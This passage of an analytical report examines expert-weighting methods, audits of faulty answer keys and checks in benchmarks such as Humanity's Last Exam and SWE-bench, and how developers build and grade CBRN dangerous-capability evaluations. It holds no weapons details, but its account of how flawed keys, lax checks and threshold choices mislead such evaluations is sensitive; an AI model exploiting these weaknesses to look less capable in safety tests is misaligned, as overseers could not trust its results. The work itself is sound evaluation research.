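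Cooke helped to write all of these comparisons, and he disputes some less favourable ones by other researchers. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, reports that he could not identify the studies behind six of the 28 entries in a paper by Lin and Cheng. He also found errors in code by Flandoli and colleagues, but fixing them did not help his case. In a study of Vesuvius, the original code had performance weighting narrowly ahead, by 0.377 to 0.365, while the checked code put it well behind, at 0.231 to 0.380. The analysts had trained the weights on only eight seeds and tested them on the other eight.

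### Unstable weights and tiny tests

Cross-validation answers the objection that early comparisons tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. The weights can still be unstable, though, and cross-validation has made this easier to see. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 questions for training. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these training sets. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 (the expert was ignored) to 1 (only that expert counted), depending on which three questions the analyst left out.

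Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method but not any particular set of weights. This is a serious limit, because a user usually has just one study and one set of weights.

Unstable weights matter because the experts who gain and lose weight often give different answers. In a study of office rents, Cooke and Goossens removed the 16 seeds one at a time. The panel's scores barely changed, but for eight of the seeds, its answers changed about as much as the experts differed from one another. A bachelor's thesis by de Nooy (2025), *Cooke's Classical Model*, ran similar tests on 49 studies and found that the scores were more stable in panels with more experts. It measured the stability of the scores, though, and the office study shows that answers can change even when scores barely do.

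The tests are also tiny. On two questions the calibration score can take only five values:

| Where the two true values fall | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| Inside the 90% ranges, on opposite sides of the median | 0.94 |
| Inside the ranges, on the same side of the median | 0.36 |
| One inside its range and one outside | 0.19 |
| Both outside, in opposite directions | 0.03 |
| Both outside, in the same direction | 0.007 |

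A perfectly calibrated panel is equally likely to score 0.94 or 0.36, so we can learn almost nothing from a single test. Averaging over 45 splits helps less than it seems to, because all the splits reuse the same ten questions. The evidence for performance weighting comes from pooling 49 studies, and any one study alone is weak evidence.

### Shuffling the experts

Cooke and colleagues have another test, which needs no held-back questions. It checks whether experts differ in skill or some were just lucky. For each seed question, a computer randomly reassigns the panel's answers among the same number of made-up experts, so each made-up expert has a mixture of everyone's answers. If the differences were only due to chance, the made-up panels would look much like the real one.

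Anna scored 0.83 with two true values outside her ranges, and Ben scored 0.002 with six. If a shuffle splits the misses evenly, each made-up baker has four and scores about 0.10. The average score then drops from 0.42 to about 0.10, and the best score drops further, from 0.83. So when panel members really differ in skill, the real panel has a higher average score than its shuffled versions.

The researchers shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. If the differences in skill between experts were only noise, the real average should beat 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three studies. It did so in 20. Some panels may still consist of people who are equally good or equally bad, and the researchers estimate that ten or eleven do.

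They also argue that equal weighting assumes experts don't really differ, so evidence that they do counts against it. This goes too far, because a user can believe that experts differ and still doubt that ten questions can measure by how much, and badly measured weights can be worse than equal ones. The shuffle shows that experts differ, but only the cross-validation tests whether weighting them by those measured differences helps.

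Without seed questions, it is hard to identify the better experts. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts rated one another. The ratings correlated with years of experience and publication records but not with performance on the seed questions. Weighting experts by citations has also done badly, sometimes producing combined answers with unacceptably poor calibration. So experts chosen for their credentials may know their field very well and still be poor at judging how sure they should be.

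### Seeds that share a surprise

The calibration score treats every seed as a separate piece of evidence, but seeds are often related. One panel on political violence had 21 seeds, eight of which were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different regions of the world. If 2016 was unexpectedly violent everywhere, all eight true values would fall near the top of the experts' ranges or above them, and the score would count an expert's single mistake eight times.

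Calleo simulated this in an October 2026 paper. All the experts in the simulation below were perfectly calibrated, so about 5% should score under 0.05. The last column gives the number of unrelated seeds that would carry as much information as the related ones.

| Seeds | Scoring under 0.05, unrelated seeds (%) | Scoring under 0.05, strongly related seeds (%) | Equivalent number of unrelated seeds |
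|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 6 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 24.8 | 9 |
| 30 | 5.2 | 39.1 | 10 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 57.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 68.4 | 13 |

The 68% rate is for 100 seeds, far more than any normal study uses. With the usual ten, the worst rate was 14%. Adding more related seeds raises the rate because the score counts them as new evidence when they mostly repeat what earlier seeds showed.

Calleo then estimated the effect in three real studies. The 21 seeds on political violence gave about as much information as 11 unrelated ones, 18 seeds in a second panel on terrorism and conflict gave about as much as 13, and 20 seeds on oil and economic growth gave about as much as 11. These figures depend on assumptions about how the seeds are related. Under other reasonable assumptions, the 21 seeds were equivalent to between 8 and 15 unrelated ones. If the true values all come out higher than an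 expert thought, the expert may be biased or a single surprise may have raised them all, and no statistical method can fully separate these explanations with only one set of true values.

The experts on the political violence panel still scored poorly after the correction. All 15 who answered every seed had originally scored below 0.001, and the usual procedure gave one of them 98% of the weight. The correction raised that expert's score to 0.047, but the others remained far lower. Across a wider set of 45 published studies, 75% of experts scored below 0.05. That figure would be 53% if each study's seeds carried only half the information they appear to. Some experts who fail the test may therefore be better than their scores suggest, but many would still fail.

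Correcting the scores did not improve the weights in Calleo's simulated panels. On new questions, the corrected weights did about as well as the ordinary ones or slightly worse. The ordinary score was too harsh on every expert, but it penalised the weaker experts most. The cut-off made a much bigger difference. With no cut-off, so that every expert kept some weight, the ordinary weights beat equal weighting by 16% to 19% on a standard measure of error. With the optimised cut-off, they ranged from 6% better to 1% worse. These results favour Aspinall's practice of giving every expert some weight, although Calleo invented the simulated experts' faults.

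Related seeds also weaken the cross-validation results. If the analyst splits eight questions about the violence of 2016 at random, the same surprise affects both the training and test questions. An expert who happened to expect a violent year does well on both, which looks like lasting skill. The shuffle has the same weakness, since that expert's good answers would stand out. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split. Until someone redoes the 49 studies that way, it is unclear how many of the 42 wins would remain.

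### Panels close to biosecurity and cyber

Most of the evidence comes from fields far from weapons or hacking, but a few panels came closer.

| Subject | Experts | Seed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of bioterror agents on people | 9 | 10 |
| Terrorism | 7 | 10 |
| Political violence | 16 | 21 |
| SARS | 9 | 10 |
| Information security | 13 | 10 |

The first three are among the 49 studies, and the other two are in the older set that Cooke and Goossens compiled. Cooke lists "Health Protection England" as the client for the bioterror panel, which Aspinall ran. Vicki Bier ran the terrorism panel for the University of Wisconsin and CREATE, a US research centre on terrorism. The bioterror report is confidential and the terrorism data are unpublished, so outsiders can't check how well the seed questions matched the real ones. The panels still show that specialists in sensitive subjects will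 answer scored questions, and that analysts can find at least ten such questions to ask them.

The experts in all these studies estimated quantities, such as a rent, a rise in sea level or a number of attacks. They did not judge whether a test's answer key was correct or how hard a question would be for a novice. The gain from performance weighting came from narrower ranges, and an answer such as "the water was too hot" has no range to narrow. Experts who estimate quantities well may also be good at spotting a wrong answer key, but none of these studies tested that.

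## Audits of expert-written answer keys

Evidence on answer keys comes from audits of general academic tests, in which reviewers check the official answers to questions that specialists wrote. Several teams have audited Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of 2,500 very hard questions. Its rules barred questions about weapons of mass destruction, but its writers had much the same job as people who write CBRN questions.

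### Writing and reviewing the exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, organised the exam. They and the HLE Contributors Consortium report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Each sent in a question, an answer and a written solution. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, and chemistry 7%. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

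Contributors first had to test their questions on leading AI models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question could go forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. One to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then helped the contributors improve each question. In a second round, organisers and reviewers chose which questions to keep.

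The reviewers did not have to confirm that the answers were right. Their instructions, given in the preprint of the same paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), included a five-minute limit. The organisers later explained that because many submissions were highly specialised, they had asked reviewers to judge whether a question followed the guidelines and had not expected them to verify the whole solution. After releasing the exam, the organisers invited the public to report errors.

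David Rein and colleagues had used a more demanding check for GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions. They had other experts in the same field answer the questions. Those experts matched the answer key 65% of the time, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised in hindsight. The experts and the key still differed on about a quarter of the answers, and the figure doesn't show which was wrong.

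Easier tests also have faulty answer keys. Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked part of MMLU in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2025) and estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained an error. In virology, the subject closest to biological weapons tests, they found errors in 57% of the questions they examined. They counted wrong keys, unclear questions and questions with several right answers as errors.

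### How filtering concentrates bad keys

Keeping only the questions that models fail makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of wrong keys. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them have a wrong key. The models solve 80% of the other 950, so 760 drop out and 190 remain. On the 50 with a wrong key, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If no model happens to give the key's wrong answer, all 50 stay. The test now has 240 questions, of which 50, or 21%, have a wrong key.

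More generally, if b is the share of submissions with wrong keys and s is the share of sound questions that the models solve, then

share of wrong keys after filtering = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s))

The share rises quickly as the models get better:

| Sound questions that models solve (%) | Sound questions left | Wrong keys left | Wrong keys after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 5 |
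| 50 | 475 | 50 | 10 |
| 80 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| 90 | 95 | 50 | 34 |

These numbers are invented, but the exam's real filter was about as strict, letting through only about 19% of attempts. If every wrong key passed the filter, an error rate of 18% among the questions that passed would require wrong keys in only about 3% of attempts. Careful experts could easily make mistakes that often. This estimate is rough because some contributors probably edited questions and tried them again, later reviews must have removed some wrong keys, and the filter rejects a question if a model makes the same mistake as the writer.

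The same thing would happen to a dangerous capability test if its developer dropped every question that current models could answer. In the 240-question example, a model that knew everything would score 79%. If the developer had decided that a score of 80% would be worrying, no model would reach it, however capable.

### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' figures

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse found that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the official answers conflicted with published literature. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it combined human review with AI analysis and then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

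The exam's organisers have published lower figures, which count different things:

| Check | Questions | What counted as a fault | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Answer conflicts with published literature | 29 |
| Organisers, general audit | All subjects | Fault remains after auditors, organisers and the writer discuss it | 15.4 |
| Organisers, targeted review | Biology, chemistry and health | Fault remains after several reviewers and the writer have had their say | 18 |
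| Same review, stricter rule | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one reviewer disagrees with the answer | 25 |

The organisers call the 15.4% an "expert disagreement rate", but the auditors were students from top US universities, who solved a sample of questions in full. There were two rounds of 200 questions each, though Phan and colleagues give 300 in the preprint. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar problems, and then audited a new sample. With 200 questions, the margin of error on the 15.4% is about five percentage points either way. The rate covers the whole exam, most of which isn't chemistry or biology, so it doesn't contradict FutureHouse's figure.

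The 18% and the 25% come from counting the results of one review, of a subset like FutureHouse's, in two ways. The organisers defend the lower figure on the grounds that a single reviewer can miss something. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an important source confirming the answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. But the lower figure also depends on a discussion that includes the question's writer, who has a reason to defend the question if it won them a prize or co-authorship. The 25% is just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range, so the two sides seem to disagree more about how many objections it takes to call a question faulty than about what reviewers found.

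FutureHouse's method could also reject some good questions. The organisers wanted questions based on contributors' own experiments, which are hard to confirm from published papers. In some multiple-choice questions, the task was to pick the most plausible option, but outside reviewers looked for a source that proved the answer without any options. These objections are fair, but they don't justify an answer that published work contradicts. The writer's unpublished experiment might still be right, but it isn't available to a model or a reviewer.

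### Repairing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team works at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, to show where their answers repeatedly differed from the key. In-house experts then kept a question unchanged only if there was positive evidence that both the question and the answer were sound.

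The second stage was for questions that looked flawed but fixable. Two teams of experts proposed corrections independently, AI models suggested others, and in-house experts chose or combined them. They were allowed to correct a question but not to change what it tested. The results were:

| Outcome | Questions | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27 |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46 |
| Left as uncertain | 689 | 28 |

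Many revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so the 73% figure shouldn't be read as the share of answers that were bad. The scores give a better idea of how many changes mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed and 10 points on the text-only exam as a whole, so the changed questions must have been about a quarter of that exam. Some of those changes were only to notation.

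All the models did much better on the corrected version, as these results for six of them show (in % correct):

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
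| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The six models rank in the same order on the original and corrected exams, so the original works almost as well for finding the best model. But a safety threshold depends on the score itself, and if the corrections are right, every original score was about 8 to 12 points too low.

The results also fit the filtering effect. GPT-5.2 got about 40% of the unchanged questions right and 52% of the repaired ones, as calculated from its scores. Sound questions passed the filter only if they were hard, but easy questions could also pass if their keys were wrong, and these become easy again once the keys are fixed. The comparison is rough because the unchanged questions include uncertain ones whose keys may still be wrong.

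Part of the gain may have come from using AI models to help with the repairs. The prompt for proposing a correction included earlier answers from models. If the experts leaned towards those answers when they were unsure, scores would rise even where the new key was no better than the old one. Zhai and colleagues write that they did not treat agreement among models as proof, and that experts made the final decisions. That reduces the risk, but the experts still saw the models' output.

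Wrong answer keys also distort calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key is wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. On questions with faulty wording, the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the wording was fixed, so low confidence may help auditors find unclear questions.

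### Wrong keys, unclear questions and open disputes

Zhai and colleagues sort faults into 19 types, of which five concern the question, ten the written solution and four the answer. An answer can be incorrect, incomplete, too vague to check, or garbled in its notation. In every subject where they made repairs, most faulty answers were incorrect, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

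One medical question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most of the eye's movements and asked where the damage was. The answer in the key was the reticular formation, a network that runs through the brainstem. The experts changed it to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

In other cases, the error was in the question. One chemistry item used incorrect molecular masses, so its equation had no solution and replacing the answer alone would not have helped. The experts corrected the masses, which made the item usable again.

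Some items are harder to classify. One computer science question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question was how often drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The answer in the key was slightly less than always, because computer chips carry out the two steps in slightly different ways. The experts changed this to always, which is true of the algorithm in theory. They classed the original answer as incorrect, but it is reasonable for real computers, so the item could also count as an unclear question.

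Real scientific disagreement is the hardest of these to measure. Zhai and colleagues classed a question as uncertain if experts could not settle their differences, but also if it needed unusual assumptions, an authoritative outside source or expertise that the team lacked. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could judge correctness reliably. In engineering and the humanities, about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers that had not passed the first stage were classed as uncertain. These high proportions may reflect the reviewers' expertise more than disagreement within those fields.

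In biology and medicine, Zhai's reviewers judged 59% of the answers that had not passed the first stage to be valid and 38% invalid, and left only about 3% undecided. That small share is hard to reconcile with the view of the exam's organisers that high rates of disagreement in health and medicine are partly due to the complexity of the subject. Either most of the faulty answers were plain mistakes, or the reviewers were overconfident.

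An expert can correct a wrong key or rewrite an unclear question, but nobody can write a correct key for a question that scientists haven't settled. If such a question stays in the test, a model gets the mark for agreeing with whoever wrote the key.

### When a program does the marking

Even when a program grades cyber tasks, someone has to write its checks, and those can be as wrong as an answer key. The most detailed public audits concern SWE-bench, a test of ordinary software repair with tasks drawn from past fixes to open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, and a program runs hidden checks on the model's fix.

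The original SWE-bench had so many faulty tasks that OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each task independently, and OpenAI published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59% of the 138 tasks, all of which had passed the first review.

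In 36% of the 138 tasks, the checks required a detail that a correct fix didn't need. One set of checks passed only if the model had created a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the task description. In another 19%, the checks covered features that the description left out. One task described a single bug, but its checks came from a fix for three bugs.

The audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, so its 59% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole test. Even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all fine, roughly 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are faulty, and a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The leading score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so models may have been running out of tasks that they could fairly solve.

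Models can also pass tasks they shouldn't be able to. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the checks required a new setting that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. Contamination of this kind raises scores and faulty checks lower them, so the total can look believable even when both problems are present.

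OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34% of the public tasks. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200, or 27%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had passed.

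Some broken tasks can still be solved. Leading models passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which would be impossible if 30% had no solution. Some checks were too lax, so incomplete fixes could pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common verdict was that the checks were too lax, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents.

Checks can also be too generous in cyber tests. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues present a checklist for tests of AI agents. They report that applying it to CVE-Bench, in which agents try to exploit known flaws in web applications, reduced overestimation of the agents' performance by 33%.

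### Whose verdict counted

None of these audits reports scoring its reviewers on questions with known answers or giving better reviewers more weight. The closest example is Humanity's Last Exam, where Phan and colleagues report that the organisers picked second-round reviewers for the quality of their earlier reviews. The organisers judged that quality by their own opinion of the reviews, not by a record of how often the reviewers were right.

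The auditors instead added reviewers and escalated disputes. The exam's organisers sought consensus, while Zhai and colleagues let in-house experts make the final decision. For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had the engineers assess each task before seeing the automated analysis, so that it would not sway them. OpenAI sent disagreements and low-confidence cases for further review.

The results depended on the method. For the biology, chemistry and health questions, counting a single objection raised the rate from 18% to 25%. For SWE-bench Pro, using engineers instead of AI agents with a researcher raised it from 27% to 34%. Nobody measured how often the reviewers themselves were wrong, so we can't tell from the audits which figure in each pair is more accurate.

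## How experts check and grade CBRN evaluations

Outsiders could audit Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench because anyone can look up the questions and answers. Developers keep many CBRN tests private, partly to keep the answers out of training data and partly because the questions could help an attacker. Readers can't check the answer keys to these private tests, so they have to judge a test by what its developer discloses about the people who wrote and graded it.

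### What developers should disclose

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests. A developer earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a whole point for the full version. The researchers took comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies before publishing the standard in August 2025.

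At minimum, a developer must say how the answer key was made. If it built its own test, it must give the qualifications and affiliations of the people who wrote the key. For an unmodified public test, it only has to name the test and the designers' institution. For the full point, the developer must also say whether anyone checked the key and what happened to ambiguous questions.

When people grade written answers, the developer should at least report their qualifications, whether they worked blind and whether they largely agreed. A full report also includes the number of graders, how the developer found them, how many marked each answer, how they settled disagreements, and a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa. In an invented example of good reporting, three graders mark every answer and disagree on 23% of the questions. They discuss each of those for 15 minutes and drop the ones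 they can't settle, which removes 7% of the answers.

Similar rules apply to an expert baseline, the score that human specialists get on the same test. The developer should report who the specialists were, how many took part, the margin of error, and any difference between their version of the test and the model's. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives looser advice, recommending that reports on studies with human participants describe how much biology those people know.

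STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn the full point for its answer key by stating that nobody had checked it. The criterion on agreement applies only to written answers that people grade. For a multiple-choice test, a developer doesn't have to report how often its experts disagreed about the key, although it should explain what it did with ambiguous questions. No criterion covers whether the experts were tested on questions with known answers, so a report may give a grader's credentials, such as a PhD in microbiology, without showing how often that grader is right.

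### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard. The developers published their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have been aiming to meet it.

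Together, the three reports met far more of the criteria than any one of them did. At least one report met the minimum for 16 of 23 criteria, and at least one met the full version for eight of those. But the best-documented test in the o3 report met only 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. None of the developers gave an example question from any of their tests or said what results would have changed their conclusion about the model.

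Outside organisations had written most of the tests, sometimes together with the developer. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, on two sets of questions. Anthropic used tests from several suppliers, including SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biology tests for AI models, and the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte supplied a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell from Anthropic's description whether those questions tested factual recall or planning. With so few questions, one error in the answer key would move the score by three percentage points.

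Even with a detailed rubric, the researchers needed judgment to decide whether a report met a criterion. Two of the three usually assessed each test independently and wrote down their reasons, though only one person made the first assessment of the Gemini report because time was short. All three then met to discuss the differences and voted in the few cases where they couldn't agree. They also sent their verdicts to the companies for comment. They accept that other reasonable people might reach different verdicts, so a difference of one or two criteria between reports means little.

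### Who wrote and graded the items

Two other reports give more detail about the experts' work. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a small model for writing computer code, which Meta released for anyone to download. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, describe Amazon's tests of what was then its most capable model. Both companies used public tests as well as the ones in this table:

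| | Meta's own biology tests | Amazon's biology prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Multiple choice: 300 questions on laboratory knowledge and 400 on protocols | 120 prompts with free-form answers |
| Who produced the items | The firm Frontier Design Group and outside experts | The firm Nemesys Insights |
| Number of experts | Not stated | Three, who graded every answer |
| Expert baseline | None | None |
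| Disagreement between experts | Not stated | Not stated |

Meta explains how the experts wrote the items, but not who they were. They listed the laboratory work that an attacker would need to do, then replaced the dangerous organisms with safer ones that have similar properties, and wrote questions about those. For the protocol test, they wrote detailed procedures for 15 of the safer organisms and added variants, for a total of 60 protocols. This method should make the items more relevant than general biology questions, but Meta doesn't say whether a second group of experts checked the answer keys.

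The 69.5% that Meta's model scored on the single-answer knowledge questions is also hard to interpret without an expert baseline. Meta's conclusion doesn't depend much on that figure, though, because the company argued only that its model was no more dangerous than three others that people could already download. Errors in the answer key affect a comparison like this less than they affect an individual score, as the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam showed.

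Amazon's experts scored each answer blind from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and safety. Nova Premier answered 78 of the 120 prompts directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy, 6.6 for completeness and 4.2 for safety, where a lower safety score means a safer answer. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability that is necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's biology threshold.

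Krishna and colleagues report only these averages, which could hide serious disagreement. Three experts who each score an answer 4 for safety produce the same average as three who score it 10, 1 and 1, where 10 is the most dangerous score possible.

Developers sometimes get credits wrong at first. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and two days later added a note that the Center for AI Safety had contributed to the virology test.

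### Expert baselines

Meta reports expert scores for three multi-select tests from SecureBio. The experts scored 33% on molecular biology, 31% on human pathogens and 22% on virology. Meta's model scored 32.7%, 31.2% and 23.8%, so the company describes it as roughly level with the experts.

Experts can agree with the key about most of the options in a multi-select test and still fail most of the items, because one mistake on any option loses the mark. Suppose an item has five options and an expert judges each one correctly 75% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the expert gets the whole item right only 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of the time. An expert who scores 22% has disagreed with the key on 78% of the items, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the expert's mistakes and how much from errors in the key.

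Meta reports a margin of error of ±0.0 for each expert score and ±6 to ±8 points for its own model. The experts' real margin can't be zero. The molecular biology score, for example, is the median for a group of biologists who each answered questions in their own field, and a different group would have had a different median.

In the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, Google compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which gave an impression of steady progress. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. With those scores added, the results suggest expert-level knowledge. But the comparison on the virology test unfairly favored the model, because the experts had taken the multi-select version and Gemini had taken an easier one with a single right answer.

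The easier format can also hide progress. OpenAI used it for o3, which scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When SecureBio later tested both models on the multi-select version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet published its recommended format when OpenAI released its report, so OpenAI probably could not have followed it.

Comparisons between people and models also depend on the time and resources each had. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside commentary on Anthropic's September 2026 tests, looks at a biology task that gave people two to three hours and the model two hours of tool use and one million tokens. Judging by cost, the reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. Cost is a crude way to compare a scientist with a computer program, but a gap that large could make the model look weaker than it is.

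A developer can use an expert baseline to rule out danger only while models score below it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI's model, like earlier OpenAI models, scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the model as High in biological and chemical risk. The answer key is also harder to check once a model outscores the experts, because when the model's answer differs from the key, the available reviewers are people who match the key less often than the model does.

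Developers then have to rely more on experts' opinions of open-ended work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The outside reviewers agree with the second conclusion but worry that it rests mainly on experts' assessments. They think fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They also criticise Anthropic for not disclosing any independent check of this conclusion.

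### Amazon's 2026 grading study

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used many more experts. The researchers work at Amazon, or did during the study, and at Nemesys Insights, which had graded Nova Premier. They asked people with little specialist training to write attack plans for fictional scenarios in all four CBRN fields, some with an AI model's help and some with only a search engine. Experts then graded the plans.

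Twelve technical experts graded chemical plans, 12 graded biological plans, 11 radiological and 11 nuclear. They had completed or nearly completed a PhD in the field, knew about the weapons themselves, or had spent decades in technical jobs at nuclear reactors. The 32 operational experts, who graded plans in all the fields, knew about terrorism or organised crime from research or from police, military or intelligence work. These numbers add up to 78, but the paper gives the total as 67, probably because the radiological and nuclear experts were mostly the same people. If all 11 graded both kinds of plan, the total is exactly 67.

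Going by the group sizes in the paper, there were about 700 plans. Each one got between four and six ratings, so the average expert must have graded roughly 40 to 65 plans. The process had several steps:

1. Staff removed any remarks that gave away the use of an AI model, so that the experts would not know which plans had been written with one.
2. Two technical experts independently scored each stage of the plan for accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale, and estimated the chance that it would succeed.
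3. Two operational experts independently estimated, for each stage, the chance that the attacker would succeed and the chance that the security forces would step in.
4. All four estimated the chance that the whole plan would deliver the weapon and, except in the nuclear scenario, the chance that it would cause mass casualties.
5. If two experts of the same kind differed by at least 3 points on the 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on a probability, a third expert of that kind graded the plan as an adjudicator.
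6. The researchers averaged the ratings.

Under the instructions, experts had to judge each stage as if the earlier ones had worked, so that one bad step didn't lower every later score. They also could not mark down a plan for using short bullet points if they were fairly sure the writer could have filled in the details. This reduces the advantage of long-winded text, but experts have to guess what the writer knew.

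In the paper and its appendices, Gupta and colleagues don't report how often they needed an adjudicator, and they don't give kappa or any other measure of reliability. The adjudication rate would have given readers a good idea of how noisy the grading was. If each expert's score differed from the right one by a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, two experts would be 3 or more points apart on about 9% of scores. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that would rise to about 38%.

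The 30-point rule is also too coarse for rare events. For biological plans, the researchers' threshold for the chance of mass casualties was 4%. One expert could say 0% and another 25% without triggering the rule, and their average of 12.5% would be about three times the threshold.

### When the two panels disagreed

The paper shows how far apart the technical and operational experts were on the plans written or revised with the model. The researchers based the thresholds in this table on how often real plots had succeeded. All the figures are percentages.

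| Outcome | Threshold | Technical experts' average | Operational experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical: delivery | 55 | 11 | 23 |
| Chemical: mass casualties | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Biological: delivery | 26 | 7 | 25 |
| Biological: mass casualties | 4 | 2.6 | 19.6 |
| Radiological: delivery | 7 | 23 | 25 |
| Radiological: mass casualties | 2 | 21 | 21 |
| Nuclear: delivery of material | 17 | 8 | 14 |

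On biological plans, the operational experts thought mass casualties were more than seven times as likely as the technical experts did, perhaps because they couldn't see the scientific mistakes. The researchers compared the lower of the two panels' averages with the threshold. This makes sense if a plan needs both good science and good organisation, but it makes the threshold harder to reach. For biological mass casualties, the choice decided the outcome, because the technical experts' average of 2.6% is below the threshold, while the average of the two panels, about 11%, is well above it. In the other six rows, both panels were on the same side of the threshold.

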